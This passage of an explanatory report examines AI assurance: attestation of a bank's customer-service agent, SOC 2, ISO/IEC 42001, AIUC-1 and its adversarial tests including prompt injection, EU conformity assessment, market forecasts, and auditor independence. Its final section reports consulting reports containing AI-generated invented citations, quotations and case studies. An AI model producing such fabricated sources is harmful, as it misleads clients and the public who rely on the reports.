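Assurers call a departure like the two missing approvals an exception, and they have to find out how far it extends. An engineer had switched off the hold one weekend in March to clear a backlog. The firm checks every refund from that weekend and finds 41 without approval, worth £4,900. The firm was somewhat lucky to find the problem, because a random sample of 60 would have missed the whole weekend about one time in four.

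The company now requires two engineers to agree before anyone can switch off the hold. It also repairs the Polish problem in late June. The firm can test and describe both changes, but they don't alter what happened between January and the repair.

Before it signs, the firm asks managers to confirm in writing that they have told it about every incident they know of. Under the IAASB's standard, it can give a clean conclusion, a qualified one ("except for" a stated problem), an adverse one, or none if it couldn't get enough evidence. It can also conclude separately on different aspects. The firm concludes that the agent met the data criterion, met the refunds criterion except for a weekend in March, and met the fraud reports criterion in English but not in Polish.

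The bank receives a document of several pages that sets out the version, period, criteria, responsibilities, work done, limitations and conclusion. The bank doesn't see the firm's working papers or the customers' conversations. It probably doesn't see the test messages either, because the company could use them to tune the agent for next year's examination.

On 1 July the company moves the agent to a new model. AIUC suggests reassessing an agent when its model, instructions, tools, permissions, customers or threats change. It also suggests limiting the work to the affected parts if the company can show what stayed the same. The firm would repeat the fraud and data tests, but the refund hold might need only a short check because it is ordinary software outside the model. ISAE 3000 doesn't require the company to order a reassessment.

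### SOC 2 and its proposed revision

The company could instead order a SOC 2 report, which uses criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) rather than the company's own. A licensed, independent accountant examines the company's controls over security and, where relevant, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, a Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation. A Type 2 report describes each test and its result, so the bank would be able to read about the March weekend in some detail.

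SOC 2 suits the refund hold and the limits on data access. It is less suited to checking whether the agent understands Polish, because the accountant mainly tests controls that the company has identified, and the company may have none for this.

The AICPA's October 2026 draft update to the SOC 2 criteria deals with AI more directly. It adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). These guide the accountant's judgement and are not tests that every company has to pass. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier.

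For now, accountants use criteria from 2017, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022. In November 2026, the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). That description matters to a bank that wants to know which agent the accountant examined. The AICPA is separately revising the attestation standards that accountants follow in such work. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, predicts more attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable (*AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*).

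### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

Auditors assess a company's AI management system in two stages before certifying it under ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. They first review the system's documents and design, then examine how it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

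ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for certifiers, adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of its clauses in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits under another name or outsource the certification audit.

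Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can substitute, so a leader could qualify without having worked on an AI audit.

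The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The software company may therefore tell the bank that it has a certified management system, but it may not imply that the agent is certified.

### AIUC-1 and KPMG's 900 tests

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify individual AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls across safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by a company that sells a certified customer-service agent, lists data leakage, unsafe use of tools and weak procedures for handing cases to humans among the risks covered. An AIUC-1 certificate addresses the bank's questions much more directly than a management-system certificate does.

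Certification against AIUC-1 usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, which sells the audits and was the first auditor AIUC accredited. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the company's safeguards and help to close them. AIUC then runs technical tests, including adversarial ones, and an outside auditor examines the evidence against the standard. BSI offers this examination as an audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate, so it tests and certifies safeguards that it may have helped to improve.

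AIUC also repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. If a supplier moved its agent to a new model on 1 July, AIUC would retest it within about three months, while a bank relying on an annual SOC 2 report might wait much longer for new evidence. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a supplier can decide which product, tools and data flows to submit.

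In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that its US firm was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to receive AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers one platform, aIQ Capture, which KPMG built to gather knowledge about organisations. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks and attempts to provoke false statements and unsafe content.

KPMG's announcement doesn't give the pass rate, the number of tests of each kind or the seriousness of any failures. Even if AIUC had divided 900 tests evenly among its six areas and the platform had passed them all, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only failure rates above 2% in each area. That limit also assumes that the tests resembled ordinary use, but many were attacks. The certificate is decent evidence that outsiders tried hard to break this platform, but not evidence about KPMG's other AI tools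 or how well aIQ Capture does its job for a client.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers the supplier's general controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. A bank that receives both should still check that they cover the same product and roughly the same dates.

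### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a supplier puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and managing workers, the supplier does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. This is not independent assurance, because no outsider has to reach a conclusion.

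Suppliers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official EU standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. AI in a product covered by existing EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body.

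If the software company also sells in the EU, its customer-service agent probably doesn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but since August 2026 the company has had to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. The Act does list monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, which would cover the add-on that scores call-centre workers. The company could still carry out the add-on's assessment itself.

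None of these assessments is compulsory under the AI Act yet. The EU agreed in May 2026 to delay the duties for Annex III systems until December 2027, according to the AI Governance Handbook, an unsigned online guide. The duties for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the final changes also address overlaps between the AI Act and other product laws, particularly for machinery.

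| Form | What it examines | Who may perform it | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 attestation | Whatever the parties agree, against suitable criteria | Usually accountants; others who meet comparable ethical and quality rules | Covers a stated date or period | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and up to four related subjects | Licensed, independent accountants in the US | Type 1 covers one date, Type 2 a past period | Much of how an agent behaves in conversation |
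| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | Certifiers, ideally with accreditation | Three years, with annual surveillance | Whether a particular product works well |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and tested behaviour of a chosen agent | AIUC, with auditors that it accredits | Annual audit and quarterly retests | Other agents, and the buyer's own configuration unless the scope includes it |
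| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system's compliance with the AI Act | Usually the supplier, in some cases a notified body | No fixed term for self-assessment, up to four or five years for a notified body's certificate; a substantial change requires a new assessment | Systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk |

### Two designs from researchers

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another framework. The criteria are public, the auditors have standard training and accreditation, and at least part of the result is published. Lam and colleagues work for the AI auditing company BABL AI and developed the method partly through their own work under New York City's bias audit rules. They insist on publication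 because AI auditors often sign confidentiality agreements, which prevent outsiders from judging either the system or the audit.

The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests the company has done. Lam and colleagues build their procedure around verification. The auditor first learns about the system from questionnaires or interviews, and the company then submits its evidence. They think this is more efficient for companies with internal audit teams, and that auditors may judge a test more impartially if they didn't run it, but they accept that direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. For the bank's agent, verification would expose the Polish problem only if the company had tested Polish or the criteria required it to.

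Kim and colleagues designed their prototype for earlier and broader use. They wanted the method to examine both process and results, include everyone from executives to affected communities, give assessors clear instructions, recommend improvements and have evidence that it works. The assessor starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, then interviews each group using prepared questions. The assessor uses a scoring grid to compare the answers, data and test results with good practice, and a template to report the findings. For the customer-service agent, the assessor would talk to call handlers and bank customers, whom an accountant might never meet.

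The researchers tried the prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report that the method was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system, though assessors need to adapt it and apply it at the right time. The evidence is encouraging but early, because the researchers conducted both trials themselves, and two cases can't show that other assessors would find the same problems or that the systems later treated people better.

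### What the assurer can't see or measure

The software company didn't build the language model inside its agent. The accounting firm can send the model thousands of messages, but it can't inspect the training data, and the developer may change the model without telling the firm. In a SOC 2 report, the company can exclude a supplier's controls and list the ones it assumes the supplier has. The bank would then need evidence from the model's developer as well. AIUC would like developers to notify customers of changes. It would also like financial institutions to share assurance about common suppliers, with each institution still checking its own configuration.

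Companies may also resist showing assurers their code. When Schellman sought accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the American accreditation body initially wanted clients to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, said in Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* that few companies would agree. The accreditor accepted her objection, which left open how an auditor should deal with bias and false statements without seeing the algorithm. ISO/IEC 42006 now requires certifiers to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, including source code and raw data. If they can't audit adequately without it, they must tell the client that the audit can't take place until the client arranges access.

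Accountants have detailed rules for when a sale counts as revenue, but nobody has agreed how often an AI customer-service agent may miss a fraud report, or whether inventing a branch's opening hours is the same kind of error as inventing a refund policy. Lam and colleagues warn that auditors without standard procedures have to devise their own, so the quality of their work may vary. Even with a written standard, assessors may have to rely on judgement. Zeltser notes that they do so for AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society, some of which can be satisfied by documents alone.

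In the example, the company and the accounting firm chose the 99.5% threshold together. The bank could judge that threshold better if it knew how many fraud reports its own call handlers miss, but it may never have counted them.

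## What work does it open to auditors and consultants?

If the bank has never counted the fraud reports its own call handlers miss, it could pay a consultant to count them. This would be advisory work, like most of the paid work around AI assurance. Of the nine kinds of work listed below, only the last always ends in an independent conclusion.

| Work | Typical client | What the client gets | Skills it needs most | Advisory or independent |
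|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory and risk assessment | The bank | A list of its AI systems, with an owner and a risk rating for each | Interviewing, knowledge of the business and the law | Advisory |
| Governance and control design | The software company or the bank | Refund limits, approval rules, named people in charge | Risk management, process design | Advisory |
| Readiness review | The software company, before an audit | A list of gaps against the standard | Close knowledge of that standard | Advisory |
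| Model testing | Usually the software company | Failure rates and a record of successful attacks | Statistics, programming, security | Either |
| Support for internal audit | The bank's head of internal audit | An audit plan, or specialists on loan | Auditing and IT | Advisory |
| Vendor checks | The bank's purchasing team | An opinion on the supplier's evidence and contract | Security, procurement | Advisory |
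| Board briefing | The bank's directors | An explanation of the risks and questions for executives | Plain speaking, knowledge of banking | Advisory |
| Staff training | Any employer | Workshops and exercises | Teaching, practical use of AI | Advisory |
| Formal assurance | Usually the software company, with the bank as reader | An attestation report or certificate | Gathering evidence, technical knowledge, independence | Independent |

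An AI inventory can reveal systems that a company didn't know it was using. Suppose a bank thinks it uses 12 AI systems. A consultant who goes through its software invoices and interviews every department might find 40, including a free chatbot into which the mortgage team pastes customers' letters. The consultant then rates each system by the harm it could do, so an agent that can pay refunds would rank well above a tool that transcribes meetings.

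A readiness review is a rehearsal for the audit. The consultant might ask the software company for the approvals behind 25 large refunds. If staff can't find three of them, the company can fix its record-keeping before an assurer asks for the same documents. The company shouldn't present the resulting list of gaps to the bank as an assurance report.

Vendor checks may have the most potential clients, because far more organisations buy AI than build it. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, Buckley (2026), who works for the technology trade association techUK, says that most organisations running essential services such as energy and water buy their AI. She sees the decision to buy as a good moment to check a system. For the bank, a consultant would read the supplier's assurance report, check whether it covered Polish, and draft a contract clause requiring the supplier to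 announce any change of model.

Model testing can be advisory or assurance work. If the software company hires a data scientist to find faults before launch, the work is advisory. An independent assurer could use the same 600 Polish messages as evidence for a formal report. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA says that engagements on how well a system functions are more likely at its developer, while those at businesses that use it may focus on governance. If so, testers will mostly work for the software company, and the bank will mostly hire governance specialists.

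### What the firms launched

In June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell AI assurance, according to City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools*, which drew on the Financial Times. PwC (2025) launched its services in the US on 3 June and called them "first-to-market". PwC can only have been first among the large accounting firms, because BABL AI, a specialist, was already auditing algorithms under New York City's rules.

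PwC's US firm listed independent assurance together with related services, such as comparing a client's procedures with leading practice. PwC UK (2025), which followed on 22 July, separated them more clearly. It described its formal assurance over AI controls, under standards such as the IAASB's, as new and distinct from its existing advisory and testing work.

On 25 September 2025, KPMG announced a wide range of services under the heading of AI assurance. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) lists risk assessments, tests of controls, model validation, checks on how new AI affects a company's financial reporting, and attestation against a standard such as SOC. A buyer who wants something to show outsiders would do well to ask for attestation by name.

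Deloitte (2026) announced the widest range of services, on 12 August. It offers SOC reports, governance design, assessments of readiness for standards, help with strengthening internal audit and developing an AI strategy, and workshops where staff try out prototypes. A firm can't always sell all of these to the same client, because it might end up judging its own work. Deloitte cited its own survey, in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them. The gap suggests a need for governance work, but it doesn't show how many of those companies would pay for an independent report.

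In June 2025, City AM reported that EY's British firm was "still quite a way away" from a launch. In the Journal of Accountancy, Richard Jackson, who leads EY's work on AI in assurance, described a gradual approach in which EY has been updating its SOC reports and developing attestation services that cover an AI system from development to retirement.

Smaller firms have also found work. Schellman built a business on ISO/IEC 42001 certification and AIUC-1 audits, which are narrower than the Big Four's products but easier for buyers to identify. In September 2026, Grant Thornton opened a practice that covers assurance over risk, technology, sustainability and trust (O'Bannon, 2026, *Grant Thornton Launches Enterprise Assurance Services Practice*).

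PwC, KPMG and Deloitte gave no fees, client numbers or revenue for AI assurance when they announced these services, so outsiders can't tell how much clients have bought. Marc Bena, the chief technology officer for audit at PwC UK, said that client demand was growing and that companies with promising prototypes were hesitant about "pressing go". In ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), Tim Gordon, a co-founder of the consultancy Best Practice AI, guessed that more assurers were still working out what to do about AI tools than were assuring them. He said this before any of these launches, and the three firms have clearly worked out what to offer since then.

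### The comparison with sustainability

Accounting firms made a similar move into sustainability, where they check companies' figures, such as those for greenhouse gas emissions. The work is organised in much the same way, often under ISAE 3000, with accountants bringing the rules for gathering evidence and engineers or environmental scientists helping them judge the measurements. Grant Thornton's decision to put technology and sustainability into one practice therefore makes sense.

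A factory's emissions can be difficult to estimate, but a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every report. AI agents have no equivalent unit, so each engagement may begin with what Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which sells audit software, calls "scope negotiation", in which the supplier works out which risks it wants to address. Those choices help determine the criteria.

Sustainability assurance also had more legal backing. In 2022 the EU adopted a directive that would have required tens of thousands of companies to publish sustainability reports and have an outsider check them. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt most of those companies. An assurance firm that had hired for the original rules would have had too many people for the work that remained.

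AI assurance is less vulnerable to that kind of reversal, mostly because the law requires so little of it. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of most high-risk systems can assess themselves. Growth therefore depends more on whether customers and insurers insist on a report, and Gordon thinks companies could still get insurance without one. Cari Miller, who heads AI governance at the Center for Inclusive Change in the US, thinks insurers could be "a real game changer" if they stopped covering AI risks for companies that hadn't taken certain precautions.

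### How big is the market?

The UK government estimated that the British AI assurance market had a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs. Gross value added is roughly what a company earns from sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other businesses. On these figures, the average company adds just under £2 million a year and employs about 24 people. ICAEW reports that 84 of the 524 specialise in AI assurance, so most sell it alongside something else.

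These figures cover much more than independent assurance, because the government uses "assurance" broadly. Its September 2025 roadmap says that third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so much of the £1.01 billion must come from other products and services. The roadmap also mentions an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" but doesn't explain why this differs from the 524. Perhaps the larger number includes foreign companies that sell in Britain.

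Two forecasts for the 2035 market from the same government department differ by a factor of almost three. ICAEW, citing the department's earlier report, says the market could exceed £6.53 billion. The roadmap says it could pass £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18% a year to reach the lower figure and about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

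The condition about barriers probably explains much of the gap. A company that doesn't use AI has nothing to assure, so the higher forecast requires British businesses both to adopt AI widely and to pay for checks on it. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, quoted that £18.8 billion forecast when it announced a new government consortium on AI assurance. In the same announcement, Sue Daley of techUK said the market could grow sixfold if "market barriers are addressed". Sixfold growth is close to the lower forecast of £6.53 billion, so on her account even that depends on removing barriers.

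Both forecasts are best read as targets the government hopes to reach. If AI agents take over much of the testing, prices could fall, and the UK could have far more assurance in 2035 without a much larger market.

### What survives of the UK's plan?

The roadmap found that companies can't easily tell a good assurer from a bad one, much as buyers of AI can't easily judge the systems they buy. The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual assurers, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Standards for methods were still developing, and certifying methods too early might suggest a consensus that didn't exist.

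To build the profession, the government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). About six weeks later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was behind the consortium. Responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake that would make coordination harder. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reported that BCS, which leads the consortium, was awaiting official confirmation of where it would now belong.

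The consortium did survive. Its other founding members include the UK Accreditation Service, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. No accountancy body is among them, although BCS's chief executive is a chartered accountant. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in that time:

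- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurers need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it;
- requirements for the information that assurers should get from clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
- recommendations on how to build the profession, including whether to certify or register its members.

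By 30 November 2026, Buckley was describing delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", citing the consortium's work and a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so she isn't an outside judge of its progress, but the organisations she names are operating. The roadmap's £11 million fund for new assurance methods also appears to have outlasted the department, since OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in late July.

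It is less clear how much the new government cares about a commercial assurance market. Kanishka Narayan, who had said at the consortium's launch that assurance would be "a massive part of our efforts", remained AI minister after the reshuffle. His October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), covered testing by the government's own AI Security Institute, plans for incidents involving AI agents, and ways to verify developers' claims. It didn't mention the roadmap or the consortium. The statement was about security, so the omission doesn't mean he has dropped them, but the announcements that month were all about what the state would do itself.

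### Accountants or engineers?

Accountants argue that they already have the rules this work needs. Their ethics codes require objectivity and independence, their firms must have systems for reviewing the quality of engagements, and a licensing body can discipline them. Kostelec adds that their standards have "gone through due process". According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart warned that technology consultancies and internal audit teams also provide "assurance" but may not follow the same standards. Both bodies represent accountants and would like them to get the work, but the warning is reasonable. Supkis Cheek notes that "assurance" is often a regulated term, and her company uses "evaluation report" to avoid misusing it.

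Good rules don't help much if nobody on the team can recognise a misleading number. Suppose the criteria had asked only for an overall figure, and the software company reported that its agent forwards 99.8% of fraud reports. If 5% of the reports are in Polish, and the agent misses 4.5% of those and none in English, the figure is correct and above the 99.5% threshold. An assurer could check every record behind it and still not notice the higher miss rate in Polish. A statistician would probably ask for the results in each language.

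The UK government's roadmap cites research from the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An assurer who runs such a tool without understanding it could make matters worse. BCS wants AI practitioners to register with a professional body and ideally become chartered. This would give technical specialists some of the accountability that accountants claim as their advantage, and it would also bring new members to bodies like BCS.

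ISAE 3000 is open to other professions too, and the American and Canadian accountancy bodies accept that accountants may need data scientists or AI engineers on the team. At EY, Jackson favours a "two-in-the-box mentality", in which an auditor and an IT professional assess the risks together. People largely agree on who should be on the team, but it is harder to settle who decides when the team has done enough work. An engineer might run 600 good tests without checking that the company had supplied the live version of the agent, while an accountant might confirm the version but accept 60 tests, which is far too few to support a threshold of 99.5%.

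### Learning the job

Firms say they struggle to find people with the right mix of skills. For the roadmap, the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need and found that every auditing role requires knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the client's industry. Governance auditors also need leadership skills and an understanding of strategy, while technical assessors need in-depth knowledge of complex AI systems. Existing descriptions of other occupations include most of these skills, but none combines them for an AI auditor.

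Miller divides the work a little differently in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025). An assessor may look at how an organisation oversees its AI, how accurately a system performs, or how its design moves data. She suggests a data scientist for performance and, for governance, an industrial-organisational psychologist, who studies how people behave at work. That seems sensible for the bank, where the refund hold depends partly on whether a tired employee reads each request before approving it.

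Miller said in May 2025 that "there's no university course for this" and described her own training as self-driven. Practitioners can get a certificate as a lead implementer or auditor for ISO/IEC 42001. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance, and BCS has a foundation certificate in the ethical building of AI. Buyers have reason to be a little careful with these qualifications, because the roadmap said in September 2025 that their quality was hard to judge and that no organisation with UK accreditation issued any certificate of competence in AI assurance.

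Many firms train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and often not practical enough. In a scheme it calls Client Zero, EY lets employees try out AI on the firm's internal systems before it offers the same ideas to clients. It also awards badges, from bronze to platinum, for further study. Gareth James, a partner at EY, thinks anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used one and helped to build one.

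A firm with hundreds of thousands of staff can afford such a scheme more easily than a specialist firm with 24, and the roadmap found that smaller businesses had particular trouble attracting and keeping qualified people. Advisory work is probably the easier way into the field for newcomers, because an inventory or a readiness review doesn't require an accountant's licence or the years of practical experience that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor must have.

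## Can assurers be independent and competent when the client pays?

A consultancy that has just finished the software company's readiness review would probably like to sell the company an audit too. The consultancy already knows the agent, so it could work faster than a rival and charge less. But it would be checking its own advice, and the company it might have to fail would be paying it for both jobs.

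### What the client controls

Suppose the company pays the firm £40,000 a year for the audit and £100,000 a year for advice. The firm could lose all £140,000 a year if it reports that the agent fails in Polish. The bank would benefit most from that finding but pays the firm nothing.

A company can get a lenient assessment without threatening anyone, by asking three firms how they would test its AI agent and hiring the one with the least demanding plan. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), companies "opinion-shop" in this way for lax evaluations. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) says that vague requirements leave auditors a lot of discretion, which gives online platforms a reason to choose auditors by the benchmarks those auditors use. Assurers of AI agents also have a lot of discretion, because there is no agreed limit on how often an agent may fail.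 In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) point to clear precedents in other fields for auditors being compromised by how clients select or pay them.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's ethics code, accepts that a fee the client negotiates and pays creates a "self-interest threat" to independence. Its code permits such fees but bans any that depend on the result. The firm must judge whether the threat is acceptable, partly by considering how much the client matters to the firm or the partner in charge.

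The code also warns about fees too low to pay for proper work, and about accountants who give way because the client knows more about the subject. The second danger is serious with AI, because even an honest firm may not understand enough to disagree with the client, and so may fail to act independently. For example, if an engineer says that the Polish failures came from unrealistic test messages, an accountant who can't judge the claim may drop the finding.

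The client also influences the scope. In the example, the software company tried to leave out Polish and gave in when the firm objected, but a firm that badly needed the contract might have kept quiet. The client may also decide who reads the result. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired the auditing company ORCAA. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) reports that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a confidentiality agreement.

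Finally, the assurer needs access to the client's logs, staff and systems. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of auditors working under contract lacked necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, while none of the in-house auditors did. Each group had at most 16 people, but the difference is large.

Assurers who take no fees from AI companies can face other doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. People also disagree about what independence means. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House's AI accord doesn't settle who counts as independent, though her firm sells independent assessments.

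### The self-review threat

A self-review threat arises when a firm judges work that it helped to produce. The code's example is an accountant who installs a client's financial system and then reports on whether it operates effectively. Even an honest accountant could still miss faults in that system. Similarly, if the consultants who designed the refund hold didn't think of a customer asking for four refunds of £49, they could easily overlook it again when they audit the hold.

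Financial auditors face strict rules on selling other services to the companies they audit. When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting. According to the CFA Institute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred audit firms from selling several other services to their audit clients and created a public regulator for auditors. In Australia, APESB's *Exposure Draft 04/21* (2021) proposed a general ban on providing public-interest audit clients, such as listed companies, with any non-assurance service that creates a self-review threat.

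These bans depend on who audits the company's accounts. If another firm audits them, AI assurance falls under Part 4B of the international code, which is milder and covers assurance other than audits and reviews of financial statements. (IESBA's *Alignment of Part 4B of the Code to ISAE 3000 (Revised)* brought its terms into line with the IAASB's standard.) Under Part 4B, the firm may not take over management's responsibilities for whatever it will examine, such as running the agent's software or deciding which of the firm's recommendations the company adopts.

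The firm may still give advice, but the company must appoint a suitably skilled person to make the decisions and accept responsibility for them. That person doesn't need to be able to do the work. If the firm has already provided a service that the code would forbid during the engagement, it must reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level or decline the job. One possible safeguard is a review by someone who wasn't involved.

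A firm could therefore recommend the £50 limit in January, let a manager at the software company approve it, and report on it in July. The firm might be wiser to decline, but the code leaves much of that decision to the firm. *Maintaining independence with nonattest services*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes similar conditions in the American code. The AICPA clarified its independence rules for attestation work from June 2026.

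Certifiers face a stricter rule, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids them from advising clients on managing AI at all. A testing company that is neither an accountant nor an accredited certifier may be bound only by its own policy on independence. Sustainability assurance has stronger rules than either, because from December 2026 IESBA (2025) applies the same independence standard to many sustainability engagements as to financial audits, and its rules are written for every kind of provider. The assurance of a software company's emissions figures could then be better protected from conflicts of interest than the assurance of its AI agent.

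IESBA plans no further changes to its code for now, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*, though it is preparing guidance on AI. But its director, Peres Jorge (2026), asked in *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation* what happens to independence when firms supply technology that feeds into what they assure, and said that technology "multiplies" the threats.

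### How good is the firms' reply?

Firms that sell both advice and assurance say that they use separate teams and service lines, that they are liable for their work, and that they have a reputation to protect.

Separate teams help with self-review, since a fresh reader may spot the four refunds of £49. They don't help much with the pressure that comes from the client paying, because a harsh report by one team can still lose the other team its client. Firms also draw the line between advice and audit in different places. A-LIGN, which sells both SOC 2 readiness assessments and audits, gives clients templates for writing any missing policies. An A-LIGN auditor may later read a policy based on one of these templates and is unlikely to find fault with it. *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry*, from Sensiba, another accounting firm, is stricter, treating security testing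 by the auditor's own firm as a threat to independence.

The assurer's liability protects the bank only if the bank can recover its losses. Because the bank didn't hire the assurer, its chances would depend on the contract and local law. A customer whose money was stolen from their account would have an even weaker claim. The NTIA, a US government agency, has suggested that healthy independent AI evaluation may depend partly on exposure to liability, perhaps for auditors themselves.

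Reputation is a better argument for trusting large firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its rivals remember that. But a mistake harms a firm only if somebody discovers it. Missing cash tends to be discovered eventually, whereas a fraud report that the agent filed as a billing question may not be. A firm may also benefit from a reputation for rigour among banks and a separate one for being easy to work with among the software companies that hire it.

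Financial auditing has all these protections and a public inspector too, yet the problem persists. Ho's *Former SEC Chief Accountant* reports the views of Lynn Turner, who held that post at the US securities regulator. Turner said that audit quality had improved over a decade but seemed to have levelled off, and that inspectors kept finding relatively high rates of deficiencies. Turner blames an "inherent bias" towards pleasing the client who pays. But the improvement counts in the firms' favour, since it happened while clients were paying.

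### Invented footnotes

Clients also need to know whether these firms can use AI competently themselves. Deloitte, EY and KPMG have withdrawn or corrected reports that apparently contained AI-generated errors.

- In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to a partial refund for a $290,000 government report on welfare, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. A researcher had noticed references to papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.
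- In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described false citations in a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted an amended version, according to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*, from the accountancy body ACCA.
- In May 2026, EY withdrew a report on loyalty schemes. More than half a dozen footnotes led to web pages that didn't exist or didn't contain the information, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, which cites the Financial Times.
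- In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* says it made false claims about how UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London use AI. All four disputed them.

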